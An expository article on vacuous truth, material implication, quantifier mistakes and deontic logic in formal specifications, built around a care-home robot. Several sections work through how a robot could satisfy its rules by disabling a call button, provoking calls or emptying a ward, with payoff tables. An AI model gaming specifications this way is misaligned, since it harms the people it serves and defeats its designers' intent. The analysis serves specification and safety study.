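# Vacuous truth and quantifier mistakes when writing preferences in formal logic

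## How a preference written in logic can ask for nothing

A vacuous truth is a statement that is true because it has nothing to apply to. "Every resident who called last night got help" is true if nobody called, whatever the staff did. Logicians accept such statements as true, which is harmless and convenient in most mathematics. It causes trouble when somebody writes a preference in the same form and gives it to a machine that searches for behaviour that makes the formula true. A care home that wants its residents helped can end up with a robot that satisfies the formula without helping anyone.

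A formula that expresses a preference is a specification, which marks some behaviours as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable. *TLA+* (Lamport, 2006), a chapter on the specification language of that name, defines these terms precisely. A state assigns a value to each variable, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. A specification is a formula that is true or false of each behaviour, and the behaviours it is true of are the correct ones. We can therefore find out what a formula requires by looking at the behaviours it rules out. If it rules out none, it requires nothing, even if it looks strict.

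### Implication and quantifiers

Most preferences come with a condition, such as "if the resident calls, help." In logic this usually becomes a → b, where a is the antecedent (the "if" part) and b is the consequent (the "then" part). The connective → is called material implication, and whether a → b is true depends only on whether a and b are true.

| a | b | a → b |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
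| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The bottom two rows seem arbitrary to most newcomers. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, defines a → b as "not a, or b" and gives a good reason for them. We want "x > 20 → x > 10" to be true for every number x. If x is 25, both parts are true. If x is 15, the antecedent is false and the consequent is true. If x is 5, both are false. The general statement can be true only if all of these instances are. This differs from English, where "implies" suggests that one thing brings about the other. The connective doesn't require any such link, so "2 + 2 = 5 → 2 + 2 = 4" is true. It is an even poorer match for an "ought" with a condition attached.

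The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") range over a domain, the set of things under discussion. Lamport reduces the version with a domain to the version without one:

- ∀v ∈ S: F means ∀v: (v ∈ S) → F
- ∃v ∈ S: F means ∃v: (v ∈ S) ∧ F, where ∧ is "and"

Let S be the set of residents who called last night. "Every caller got help" means "for anything at all, if it is a caller, it got help". When S is empty, the antecedent is always false, so every instance is true by the bottom rows of the truth table, and the whole statement is true. "Some caller got help" is false because it requires an actual caller. Looking for a counterexample gives the same result, since a ∀ statement is false only if it has one, and with no callers there is none. "Every caller was left waiting until morning" is also true when S is empty, for the same reason.

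A formula is valid if it is true in every situation, satisfiable if it is true in at least one, and unsatisfiable if it is true in none. "Call or not call" is valid, "call" is satisfiable but not valid, and "call and not call" is unsatisfiable. Writers on specifications often say "tautology" for a valid formula. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so a program that can check for one can also check for the other. A preference worth writing down has to be satisfiable but not valid, and Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, list these two tests as the obvious quality checks for any specification.

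### Traces and temporal operators

A preference about a robot concerns what happens over time, so each situation is a trace, which is one run of the system written as a sequence of states with the facts true in each. Below, "call" marks a moment when the button sends a signal, "help" marks a moment when the robot is helping, and a dash marks a moment with neither.

Some authors use infinite traces and some use finite ones. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, uses finite traces because its training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. For short examples, the easiest convention is to pretend that the last state repeats forever, which comes from the tutorial *Safety versus Liveness*.

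Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary connectives. Each formula in the table is evaluated at the first moment of its trace, and ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Reading | A trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| X help | help at the next moment | call, help, – |
| F help | help now or at some later moment | –, –, help, – |
| G ¬call | no call now or at any later moment | –, help, – |
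| call U help | help comes at some moment, and call holds at every moment before it | call, call, help, – |

People can overlook two features of the operator U ("until"). First, it requires help to arrive, so a trace in which the call signal stays on forever and nobody comes does not satisfy call U help. The lecture slides *Specification Checking* define a weaker "until" as "either G call, or call U help", which would accept that trace. Second, if the robot is already helping at the first moment, call U help is true even if call never holds.

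Only two of the four operators, X and U, are needed. *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (2017) builds its formulas from these two. F help can be written as "true U help", and G help as ¬F ¬help. G can be read as ∀ over moments and F as ∃ over moments, so the oddities of empty domains also arise in statements about time.

### The care robot

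Picture a robot in a care home and a resident with a call button. The home wants every call to be followed by help, and an engineer writes

G(call → F help)

which reads: at every moment, if there is a call, then there is help at that moment or later. Here are three traces to try it on.

| Trace | What happens | G(call → F help) |
|---|---|---|
| –, call, –, help, – | the resident calls, the robot comes | true |
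| –, –, –, – | nobody calls | true |
| –, call, –, – | the resident calls, nobody comes | false |

In the trace where the robot comes, the antecedent is true only at the second moment, when there is a call, and the implication holds there because help follows two moments later. At every other moment the antecedent is false, so the implication is vacuously true. In the trace where nobody calls, it is vacuously true at every moment, whether the robot was helping with something else, charging in the corridor, or switched off.

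G(call → F help) is equivalent to ¬F(call ∧ G ¬help), which means "there is never a call after which help never comes". The formula prohibits only histories that contain such a call. Histories in which every call is answered satisfy it, as do histories with no calls, and it ranks neither above the other.

A formula is satisfied vacuously when it holds but some part of it that was meant to matter played no role. The most common kind is antecedent failure, where the "if" part never becomes true. This need not be a fault on a single trace, since the robot should stay out on a night when nobody calls. It is a fault when none of the system's traces contains a call, or when the robot is the reason nobody calls.

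The shape of the formula is entirely ordinary. Papers on verification have used the same one for decades with requests and grants in place of calls and help, and requirements for real assistive robots are full of it. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, took 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress and turned them into 117 distinct formal ones, using a NASA tool called FRET that generates temporal logic from structured English. One requirement was that the robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop moving. FRET produced, with shortened names,

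G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The left half of the formula covers tracking that fails during the run, and the right half covers tracking that is already lost at the start. Both halves are implications, so a run in which "lost" never becomes true satisfies them even if the arms move throughout. This is correct if "lost" records whether the robot has in fact lost the user. But if an engineer connects "lost" to the tracker's own alarm, a robot with a dead alarm also satisfies the formula, so the formula doesn't enforce the word "detect" in the English requirement.

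### Three ways of failing to constrain

A formula can fail to constrain a robot because it is true of every system, because it happens to be true of this one, or because the robot makes it true in an unintended way.

Truth everywhere sounds like a beginner's slip, but people who know the logic make it. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to translate requirements from English. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed v should go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote, in the notation used here with time limits added,

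F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

If the speed is at or below 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the antecedent is false at that moment, so the implication is true there, and F requires only one such moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at time zero. These are the only two cases, so the requirement is always met, even by a parked car. Fisman and colleagues give an example of a mistake a novice might make with U ("until"). The novice means "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever" but writes G(error → (error U error)). An "until" formula is true immediately if its right-hand side already holds, so error U error is true whenever error is, and the whole formula is a tautology.

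The care robot's formula is not a tautology, because a trace with an unanswered call makes it false. But any system in which calls never happen satisfies it, since by the usual definition a system satisfies a formula when all of its traces do. If the engineer's model of the care home leaves out the button or wires it to the wrong place, no trace contains a call and the model passes. Dokhanchi and colleagues point out that this can hide real problems in the model, because the engineer meant to check how the system reacts to a request and no request ever came. The formula alone doesn't reveal the fault, so their tools include one algorithm that examines only the formula and another that examines it together with test traces from the system.

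The best-known figure for how often this happens comes from hardware. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) quotes a report by engineers that, in the first verification runs of a new design, typically 20% of formulas were "trivially valid", and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. That figure is high, but it is a summary of experience, not a controlled count, and hardware designs are very different from care homes.

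In the remaining case, the agent itself prevents the requests. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard requirement that an acknowledgment must follow every request, on the condition that the environment controls the requests. That condition fails for a care robot that can reach the resident's call button. Suppose the robot can wait, help, or unplug the button, and nobody calls in the first moment. Waiting forever does not satisfy G(call → F help), since the resident might call. Going to the resident after each call satisfies it on every trace. Unplugging the button at once and then waiting also satisfies it, because "call" records a signal and there will be no more signals. Both policies are therefore permitted. If walking down the corridor carries any penalty, a search for the permitted policy with the lowest total penalty picks unplugging. This can happen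 without the robot being hostile to the resident or knowing what the button is for. An engineer who inspects the model of the care home beforehand will still find many traces with calls, since the calls disappear only once the robot has a policy.

### Impossible goals and empty ones

The opposite mistake, a specification that nothing can meet, tends to come to light sooner. Suppose the home adds two more formulas to the care robot's:

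- G(call → F help)
- G ¬help, from a rule that the robot must not touch residents
- F call, because the resident will certainly call at some point

No trace satisfies all three. A program that checks consistency will report this and, as *LTLGuard* (2026) describes, can return an unsatisfiable core, a part of the specification that is inconsistent by itself. Here the core is all three formulas, since any two of them are compatible. A planner given the same goals would find no plan. Either way, someone learns that the rules conflict and has to change one. Dokhanchi and colleagues note that robot motion planning has methods for relaxing a specification that can't be satisfied in the robot's surroundings.

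The formula F call, which requires the resident to call eventually, is easy to forget because it concerns the resident and not the robot. Without it, the specification still requires the robot to answer every call with help and never to help, but the checker reports that it is satisfiable and gives the trace –, –, –, –. No call occurs in this trace, so the requirement to answer every call is vacuously true, and the checker does not detect its conflict with the ban on helping.

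A stricter test, for realisability, would catch this problem. A set of requirements is realisable if some implementation can meet all of them whatever the environment does, and no implementation can meet these two when the resident controls the button. Chakraborty and colleagues ran such a test on the dressing robot. It flagged a requirement to confirm a command immediately when there is ambiguity or risk, which conflicted with two others requiring the robot to use several modes of communication before confirming. The test also timed out on some groups of requirements, so it may miss some impossible specifications. A realisable requirement can still be empty. Any implementation satisfies a tautology, and a robot can satisfy G(call → F help) by unplugging the button if the model allows it.

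Verification tools are lopsided in the same way. A model checker takes a model of a system and a formula and determines whether all of the system's traces satisfy the formula. If they don't, the tool produces a counterexample that an engineer can study. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999) observed that most tools offered no witness when the formula was satisfied. An engineer who gets a positive result has little reason to keep looking for problems.

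The same problems arise whether a planner uses the formula as a hard constraint, a goal or one term in a ranking. With a hard constraint, the planner discards the plans that violate the formula, so a valid formula rules out nothing. With a goal, the planner can stop once the formula is true. "Every caller has had help" is already true at the start of a shift with no callers, so the plan with no steps achieves it. In a ranking, a run might score 10 points for satisfying G(call → F help), minus the effort spent. A valid formula would add 10 to every run and change no comparison. The care robot's formula does change comparisons, and it can change them for the worse. On a night with one call, if a trip to the resident takes 3 units of effort and pulling the plug takes 1, helping scores 7 and unplugging scores 9.

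## Conditional preferences written as material implications

Someone who says "If the resident calls, I want the robot to help" prefers nights when the resident calls and gets help to nights when the resident calls and doesn't. They haven't said how a night without a call compares with either. Using the formula call → help as a goal ranks a night without a call equal to a night when the robot answers a call, because the formula is true in both cases.

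### The price of a disabled button

Suppose a call comes on a given night with probability p. The robot earns 10 if call → help is true at the end of the night. It loses 1 for a trip to the resident and 0.1 for disabling the button early in the evening.

| Policy | Expected score | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any call | 10 − p | 9.95 | 9.5 |
| Disable the button | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
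| Do nothing | 10 − 10p | 9.5 | 5 |

Disabling beats answering once p exceeds 0.1, and p is 0.2 for a resident who calls one night in five. Doing nothing never beats answering, so the formula does discourage plain neglect.

The general version is more worrying. Let R be the reward, c the utility lost by making a trip, and d the utility lost by disabling the button. Answering yields R − pc and disabling yields R − d, so disabling wins when p > d/c. Both policies always collect R, so an engineer who raises it from 10 to 1,000 to stop the robot disabling buttons will change nothing. Making the button harder to disable would help, and so would making trips easier. The residents who call most are worst affected, because their buttons are the first worth disabling.

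### Wanting a conditional to be true

Linguists have studied the same gap in ordinary speech. Kai von Fintel's *Conditional desires* discusses the sentence "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me." It starts from a simple account of wanting, in which a person wants whatever is true in all the best worlds among those they consider possible. The speaker would presumably rather not become a zombie, so the best worlds contain no zombies. "Zombie → you shoot me" is then true in all of them, but so is "zombie → you make me tea". If the speaker's wish were for a material implication to be true, they would have both wishes.

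The speaker is expressing what von Fintel calls a restricted desire, a preference for the best worlds among those where the condition is true. In his example, Dawn has bet on 8 and 11 at roulette, and if the number is odd, she wants it to be 11. On a wheel numbered from 0 to 36, "odd → 11" is true of 20 numbers, 11 and the 19 that aren't odd. Dawn loses on 18 of the 20. Among the odd numbers alone, she wants only 11.

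Von Fintel also considers replacing the material conditional with a three-valued one, which is true when both parts are true, false when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, and neither when the "if" part is false. But he points out that restricting the comparison to worlds where the "if" part is true is enough on its own. In those worlds, both conditionals reduce to the "then" part. So an engineer can keep using → as long as the program compares only outcomes where the condition holds, but will run into trouble if it scores the formula across all outcomes.

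Lang, in *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning*, has an example of such scoring, though he uses it to introduce a method. An employer can fill at most two posts from four candidates and has these goals:

- hire A or B
- if you hire B, don't hire C, written B → ¬C
- don't hire D

If each outcome is scored by the number of goals it meets, hiring nobody scores two out of three, the same as hiring B and C together. Hiring nobody gets one of its points from B → ¬C, a rule about who should work alongside B, which holds because B isn't hired.

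### Where the "ought" goes

Philosophers encountered this problem earlier in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its operator O means "it ought to be that", and in the standard version O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal world. A conditional obligation then has two obvious translations.

- O(call → help) has wide scope, because O covers the whole conditional.
- call → O(help) has narrow scope, because O covers only the consequent.

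The two readings differ when a call comes. On the narrow reading, a call together with call → O(help) gives O(help), so the robot has an unconditional duty to help. On the wide reading, O(help) does not follow. O(call → help) means only that no ideal world contains an unanswered call, which could be true because the resident sleeps through the night in all of them. To derive O(help) we would also need O(call), and nobody thinks the resident ought to call.

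The two readings are also vacuously true in different circumstances. The narrow one is vacuously true whenever there is no call, and so is call → O(¬help). The wide one is vacuously true whenever the "if" part is forbidden. If the robot ought never to drop a resident, then no ideal world contains a drop, so O(drop → fetch a nurse) and O(drop → carry on vacuuming) are both true.

Neither reading forbids disabling the button. If the button is dead all night, no call can occur, so the wide-scope rule is satisfied and the narrow-scope duty to help never comes into force. Moving the O changes what the robot may conclude after a call, but the home needs another rule to protect the ability to call.

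### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the choice between wide and narrow scope can't be made well even for a simple story. His four sentences, lightly shortened, are:

1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

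These four statements are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the rest. A translation should preserve both facts. One that follows the grammar uses O(go) for the duty to go, O(go → tell) for telling them if he goes, ¬go → O(¬tell) for not telling them if he stays home, and ¬go for the fact that he stays home.

In standard deontic logic, O(a → b) and O(a) imply O(b), because if a is true in every ideal world, and no ideal world has a without b, then b is true in every ideal world. So O(go) and O(go → tell) imply O(tell). But ¬go and ¬go → O(¬tell) imply O(¬tell) by modus ponens. Jones therefore ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which contradicts an axiom of standard deontic logic usually called D.

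The obvious response is to try the other scopes.

| Telling if he goes | Not telling if he stays | Result, given O(go) and ¬go |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | contradiction |
| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | consistent, but go → O(tell) follows from ¬go |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | consistent, but O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from O(go) |
| go → O(tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | consistent, but both conditionals follow from the other two sentences |

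In each consistent row, at least one sentence is vacuously true. Jones stays home, so go → O(tell) is true because its antecedent is false, which is the same problem that affects agents that choose actions by proving conditionals about them. O(¬go → ¬tell) is true whatever follows the arrow, because Jones goes in every ideal world.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which works through a version about a broken promise, finds that few people endorse the quick solutions it considers. Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but the two duties still clash, and in every system of the usual family one such clash makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. These systems also produce a "pragmatic oddity", in which a duty to keep the promise and a duty to apologise for breaking it together imply a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping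 it. Some logicians replace → with a stronger conditional, such as the counterfactual "if he were not to go". This stops the conditional from following merely because its "if" part is false, but several such solutions still produce the oddity.

Backup safety rules have the same form as Chisholm's third sentence. For example, a robot ought to go to the resident, and if it doesn't go, it ought to alert the night nurse. With wide scope, the backup rule is O(¬go → alert), which follows from O(go) and so adds nothing. O(¬go → play music) also follows from O(go). If the robot doesn't go, which is the case the rule was written for, the rule doesn't imply that the robot ought to alert the nurse.

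### Ranking the worlds where the condition holds

A backup rule concerns differences among the non-ideal worlds, which a ranking of worlds can express but a division into ideal and non-ideal can't. Bengt Hansson's 1969 definition, which most later work builds on, ranks the possible worlds from best to worst. O(b | a), read "b ought to be, given a", is then true when b holds in all of the best worlds where a holds. Logicians call this operator dyadic because it takes two formulas. An unconditional O(b) is the special case where a is trivially true.

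Chisholm's story now has a simple model, which ranks four worlds from best to worst. In the best world, Jones goes and tells them he is coming. In the second he goes unannounced, in the third he stays home and says nothing, and in the worst he stays home after telling them to expect him. So he goes in the best world, he tells them in the best world where he goes, and he doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays home. All of this remains true when Jones in fact stays home. The sentences are also independent. For example, if the two lowest worlds switch places, only the sentence about staying home becomes false.

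Here is how the dyadic form compares with the two older readings. For O(b | a), assume that at least one world contains a.

| Inference | O(a → b) | a → O(b) | O(b \| a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditional follows from ¬a | no | yes | no |
| The conditional follows from O(¬a) | yes | no | no |
| The conditional and a give O(b) | no | yes | no |
| The conditional and O(a) give O(b) | yes | no | yes |
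| The conditional still holds with "a and c" in place of a | yes | yes | no |

The dyadic form avoids both kinds of vacuity in the top two rows. It also blocks contraposition, the step from "if a, then b" to "if not b, then not a". Someone may want sugar if there is coffee, and still prefer coffee without sugar to no coffee. Material implication always allows this step, which gives the care robot the undesirable preference "if there will be no help, let there be no call".

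*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) develops the same idea for artificial agents that act on a user's wishes. Its formula I(b | a), read "ideally b given a", also means that b holds in the most preferred a-worlds. One example is a user who prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, unless it is late at night, when the user wants coffee despite the wait. These conditional preferences are consistent because each exception overrides the more general wish. If they are written as material implications, however, "coffee" and "delay → no coffee" together entail "no delay", so a user who only wanted to name a second choice of drink has required that coffee never be delayed.

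According to Boutilier, I(b | a) supports "see to it that b" only if a is all the agent knows, and if a is fixed or beyond the agent's control. Often the agent can change a, and then "it may be better to 'change A' than 'do B.'" The disabled button is an example. I(help | call) ranks answered calls above unanswered ones but doesn't rank a night with a dead button against either. This is an improvement on call → help, which a dead button fully satisfies. But the home still has to state that it wants the button working, or whatever else the robot is minimising will determine whether the robot leaves it working.

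Boutilier's conditional preferences can still be vacuously true. By the exact definition, I(b | a) is true if either no world satisfies a, or some a-world satisfies b and so does every a-world at least as good. (The second condition is worded this way to cover rankings in which worlds get better without end, so that there is no best one.) By the first condition, I(help | call) and I(¬help | call) are both true if calls are impossible. An engineer who leaves the button out of the model therefore gets an empty preference, just as before. But if the model does contain calls, a night without any no longer makes the preference empty.

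The main drawback appears in the middle row of the table. The robot knows that there is a call and that help ought to come given a call, yet it can't conclude that help ought to come. Conditional instructions are meant to allow this inference, called factual detachment. *Compliance and Command III*, from the philosopher Kit Fine's series on the logic of imperatives, describes the task as that of a robot that must work out what to do from the information and instructions it receives. Simply adding factual detachment back would revive Chisholm's contradiction, because the dyadic form already allows the step from O(a) and O(b | a) to O(b). With both steps allowed, Jones again ought to tell and ought not to tell. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, note that logicians have proposed two different kinds of conditional obligation in answer to the paradox, and judge that each captures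 only part of what "ought" means.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a compromise, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Their system allows the step from O(b | a) to an "actual" obligation that b only when a is fixed and both b and not-b are still possible. This works sensibly for the care robot, because the call can't be changed once the signal has arrived, so the robot has an actual obligation to help. But agents' decisions also count as fixed, so a person who has resolved to break a promise has an actual obligation to apologise and only an "ideal" obligation to keep the promise. The encyclopedia objects that Carmo and Jones don't say which of these obligations should guide action, and no one can comply with both. I would not want a care robot to be able to turn its main duty into a merely ideal one by deciding not to fulfil it.

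Letting exceptions override general wishes can also cancel unrelated wishes. Lang describes a diner who wants dessert and also wants coffee at the end of dinner, but not if there are no cigarettes. The lack of cigarettes should cancel only the wish for coffee. In the simplest versions of the method it cancels the wish for dessert too, because no stated preference specifies that this wish still holds in the exceptional situation. Lang calls this the drowning effect. An engineer who adds an exception to one of the care robot's rules could lose unrelated rules in the same way.

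Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, rank worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. They interpret a wish for b given a by comparing the most normal worlds with a and b to the most normal worlds with a but not b. Lang's slides give the example of a traveller who has no tickets, would like one to Rome, would like one to Amsterdam, and would not like both. In Boutilier's logic these desires conflict, because two things that are each ideal are also ideal jointly. Adding a normality ranking removes the conflict, because someone with a ticket to Rome normally has no ticket to Amsterdam. However, somebody has to supply this second ranking and keep it accurate.

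### Payments that are void without a call

A system that works with numbers needs a payoff, and a natural model is the conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails. Some philosophers likewise think a conditional desire is neither fulfilled nor frustrated when its condition is false. But a robot still has to compare nights when the condition is false with nights when it is true.

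Keep the earlier numbers, so that an answered call is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and let x be the payment for a night without a call. Suppose too that the robot can provoke a call for 0.1, say by moving the resident's water out of reach. Answering calls as they come yields 9p + (1 − p)x, disabling the button yields x − 0.1, and provoking a call and then answering it yields 8.9. For p = 0.5:

| Payment x on a quiet night | Answer calls | Disable the button | Provoke a call |
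|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as with call → help | 9.5 | **9.9** | 8.9 |
| 0, "the bet is off" | 4.5 | −0.1 | **8.9** |
| 9, same as an answered call | **9** | 8.9 | 8.9 |

If quiet nights earn no reward, the robot has no reason to disable buttons, but it has a reason to make residents need help. Answering is the best policy only if the reward x for a quiet night lies between 9 − 0.1/(1 − p) and 9 + 0.1/p, which for p = 0.5 means between 8.8 and 9.2. Setting x to exactly 9 works for every p, since a call then doesn't change the robot's score, and tampering only lowers it. But the engineer has to know the net value of an answered call. If each trip turns out to take 2 points off the score, an answered call is worth 8, and with x still at 9, disabling the buttons is again the best policy when p exceeds 0.1.

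Another way to make the payment void is to leave quiet nights out of the average and score the robot per call. Disabling every button then leaves no average, so the engineer needs a rule for that case. Disabling only some of them can raise the score. Suppose two residents call once each, and a trip lowers the score by 1 for the nearby resident and by 5 for the one at the far end of the building. Answering both calls gives an average of 7. Disabling the distant button gives 8.9, even after the penalty for disabling it. To prevent this, before the robot acts, the engineer has to decide which calls count, and then use that same set to compare policies.

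### When avoiding the condition is fine

Material implication still works for some rules, such as "If you make a promise, keep it." A person who never promises anything complies in full, and nobody considers this a loophole. The rule is meant only to prevent people from making a promise and then breaking it, so any way of avoiding that is acceptable.

The philosopher John Broome has defended wide scope for a large class of such requirements, especially those of rationality. Consider the requirement to intend the means you believe necessary to your ends. With narrow scope, a man who intends a burglary and believes he needs a crowbar ought to intend to get one, which is a strange result given that the plan is bad. With wide scope, he must avoid intending the burglary without intending the means, and he can do so by giving up the burglary. The difference matters here because he can still drop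 the intention. Someone who has made a promise can't undo having made it, and can comply only by keeping it or being released from it.

Vacuous satisfaction is a good outcome for many robot rules. For example, a robot may be required to stay at least two metres away from people whenever it moves faster than walking pace. A robot that always moves slowly satisfies this rule vacuously because the condition is never true. This is not evidence of a fault unless the robot needed to move faster for some other task.

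This rule differs from call → help in whether the people who wrote it mind how the condition becomes false. The robot should not suppress a resident's call, because the call carries information that the home wants, but it is free to choose its own speed. Controllers that meet a specification by making its assumptions fail raise the same question, with the environment's behaviour in place of the call.

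Sometimes one formula allows both good and bad ways of avoiding its condition. Suppose the formula is "if the robot drops a tray, it reports the drop", and "drop" is true only when a sensor records one. The robot can avoid the condition by carrying trays carefully, which is better than any report, or by switching off the sensor. The formula is vacuously true in both cases. If the worlds record only "drop" and "report", none of O(a → b), a → O(b) and O(b | a) can distinguish them. The engineer has to add the sensor's state to the description and require that the sensor stay on. Even then, the robot could cover the sensor with a cloth without violating that requirement.

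## Quantifier mistakes: wrong connective, wrong order, wrong domain

Rules for a whole care home contain words like "every", "some" and "no". An engineer has to translate these into ∀ and ∃, and the translation can go wrong even when the "if" is in the right place. We can see how much a mistake matters by listing every situation a very small home could be in and counting how many satisfy each formula.

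### "Every" goes with →, "some" goes with ∧

Three people are on the ground floor at night. Each may or may not be a nurse and may or may not be awake, so there are four possibilities per person and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations.

| Wish | Correct formula | Accepts | Faulty formula | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some nurse is awake | ∃x(nurse(x) ∧ awake(x)) | 37 | ∃x(nurse(x) → awake(x)) | 63 |
| Every nurse is awake | ∀x(nurse(x) → awake(x)) | 27 | ∀x(nurse(x) ∧ awake(x)) | 1 |

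The faulty "some" formula is false only when all three people are sleeping nurses. Anyone who isn't a nurse makes "nurse → awake" true, so two sleeping nurses and a sleeping resident satisfy the formula. The correct version is false in all 27 situations in which nobody is both a nurse and awake. Adding people makes the mistake worse. With ten people on the floor, the faulty formula is false in only one of 1,048,576 situations. It still isn't a tautology, so a validity test won't detect the mistake.

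A page from a logic course, the University of Texas at Austin's *Existentials in Implications*, has the example "there is a movie that everyone in our class hates." If "x is a movie" goes into the antecedent, any object that isn't a movie makes the claim true. The mistake is harder to see inside a longer formula. "Every resident has an assigned nurse" might become

∀r(resident(r) → ∃n(nurse(n) → assigned(n, r)))

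This is true as soon as the building contains one thing that isn't a nurse, and a chair will do.

The faulty "every" formula, by contrast, is too strict. It accepts only a floor where all three people are nurses who are awake, so a floor with one nurse on duty and two residents in bed violates it. An engineer will probably notice the mistake, because a planner that must satisfy the formula in a building with residents will find no plan. The course handout *Quantifier Translation Advice* recommends treating ∀ with "and" as a warning sign, though a writer occasionally does mean that everything in the domain has both properties. It recommends avoiding ∃ with → entirely.

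Even with the correct "every" formula, 8 of the 27 accepted situations have no nurse on the floor. With ten people the proportion falls below 2%, but an agent that can choose the situation doesn't choose at random. If it can easily send the nurses home, it will choose one of the situations without nurses.

### The order of two quantifiers

Suppose the nurses Kim and Lee work on a ward with two patients, Ana and Ben. Each nurse either attends a given patient or doesn't, so there are 16 possible arrangements.

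- ∀p ∃n attends(n, p), "every patient has some nurse", holds in 9. Each patient needs Kim, Lee or both, which gives 3 × 3.
- ∃n ∀p attends(n, p), "some nurse has every patient", holds in 7. Kim attends both patients in 4 arrangements, Lee does in 4, and one arrangement belongs to both groups.

All 7 arrangements are among the 9. In the other two, each nurse has a different patient. The gap widens with more nurses and patients. With three of each, the formulas accept 343 and 169 of 512 arrangements.

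Whether swapping the quantifiers weakens or strengthens the specification depends on what the home wants. If it wants one nurse who has seen every patient and can brief the morning shift, writing ∀p ∃n weakens the specification, and a schedule that splits the ward between nurses passes. If it only wants every patient to have a nurse, writing ∃n ∀p strengthens the specification, and the planner assigns the whole ward to one nurse or reports that no schedule exists. The effects reverse when the quantifiers are in the "if" part of a rule. For example, writing ∃n ∀p in the rule "if every patient has a nurse, the robot stays out of the ward" weakens it. The rule no longer applies when Kim has Ana and Lee has Ben, so the robot may come in.

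Temporal operators are quantifiers over moments, so their order matters too. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, a paper on a language for planning problems, contrast two constraints on toy blocks:

- (sometime (forall (?b - block) (on-table ?b)))
- (forall (?b - block) (sometime (on-table ?b)))

The first requires a single state in which all the blocks are on the table. The second requires each block to be on the table at some point, but not necessarily at the same time as the others. In a fire drill, a robot that walks residents outside one at a time, and brings each back before fetching the next, satisfies the second form without ever emptying the building. Swapping two quantifiers of the same kind does not change the meaning, so "always, for every block" and "for every block, always" are equivalent.

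"Not" also has to go in the right place. "All alarms must not be silenced" could mean that no alarm may be silent, ∀x ¬silent(x), or only that at least one must not be silent, ¬∀x silent(x). Three alarms have 8 possible combinations of silent and not silent, of which 1 satisfies the first reading and 7 satisfy the second.

### Emptying the ward

The wish "no patient is in pain" becomes ∀x(patient(x) → ¬pain(x)), or equivalently ¬∃x(patient(x) ∧ pain(x)). An empty ward satisfies this formula, so a robot that can discharge patients can make it true without treating anyone.

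A planner can reach this result just by replacing ∀ with a string of "ands" over a list of objects, such as "Ana is not in pain and Ben is not in pain." If the list is empty, so is the string, and an empty string of "ands" counts as true. Soutchanski and Liu (2025) note in *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* that classical planning usually makes the domain closure assumption, which fixes a finite list of named objects, with none created or destroyed along the way. This assumption doesn't rule out the trick, because it keeps Ana on the list of objects but doesn't keep her a patient, and a discharge makes patient(Ana) false.

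Soutchanski and Liu's planner drops the assumption. One of their examples generalises a television game in which players combine six given numbers to reach a target, using each number at most once. Each sum destroys two numbers and creates one. Suppose the goal were "every number left is even" and the numbers were 2, 3 and 5. Adding 3 and 5 would achieve it, because the odd numbers would no longer exist. Soutchanski and Liu use existentially quantified goals, such as producing the target number, which an empty domain can't satisfy.

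Moral philosophers have debated a much larger version of the empty ward. Karl Popper proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering for all, a view now known as negative utilitarianism. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would reduce suffering, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. On this view the ruler has a duty to use the weapon, though Smart thought we would surely call doing so wicked.

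This conclusion is stronger than the one about the ward. Under "No patient is in pain", a cured ward and an empty ward are equally good, so the choice between them depends on the cost of treatment. A rule that minimises total suffering ranks an empty world above any world that contains suffering, however slight.

Popper had two other principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", which the ruler presumably violates. Smart replied that the case against tyranny rests on the misery it causes in the long run, and there is no long run after the weapon goes off. An engineer can make the same mistake by adding the backup rule "never do anything that leads to patients being in pain later" to prevent reckless discharges. This rule also quantifies over future patients, and discharging people removes them from that group.

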